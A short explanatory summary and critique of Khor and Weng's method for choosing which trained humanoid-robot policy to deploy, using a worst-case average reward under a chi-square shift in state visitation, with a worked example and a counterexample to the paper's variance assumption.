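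Khor and Weng used a worst-case calculation to choose which of several trained policies to put on a humanoid robot. In one of their training runs for the Unitree G1, the average reward peaked after about 3,000 iterations, dipped, and then fluctuated until iteration 20,000. Many saved policies therefore had similar rewards in simulation, and the one with the highest reward was not reliably the best on the real robot.

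Their method records the states each policy visits in simulation and the reward in each. It then finds the lowest average reward possible if the share of time spent in each state changes by a limited amount. Suppose policy A earns a reward of 1 in 95% of the states it visits and 0 in the rest, while policy B earns 0.93 everywhere. A has the higher average, 0.95. But if the shares can change by a chi-square divergence of up to 0.05, A's worst average is about 0.90 and B's is still 0.93, so the method ranks B higher.

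Khor and Weng report that this estimate predicted performance in laboratory robot tests better than the simulated average did. They also claim to prove that it ranks policies at least as well in general, but their proof relies on the false assumption that shifting probability towards bad outcomes always reduces the variance of the reward. For example, the variance is 0.09 when a reward of 1 has a probability of 0.9 and a reward of 0 has a probability of 0.1, but it rises to 0.16 when the probabilities shift to 0.8 and 0.2. The evidence for the method therefore comes only from the robot tests, which compare ways of choosing a finished policy rather than ways of training one.
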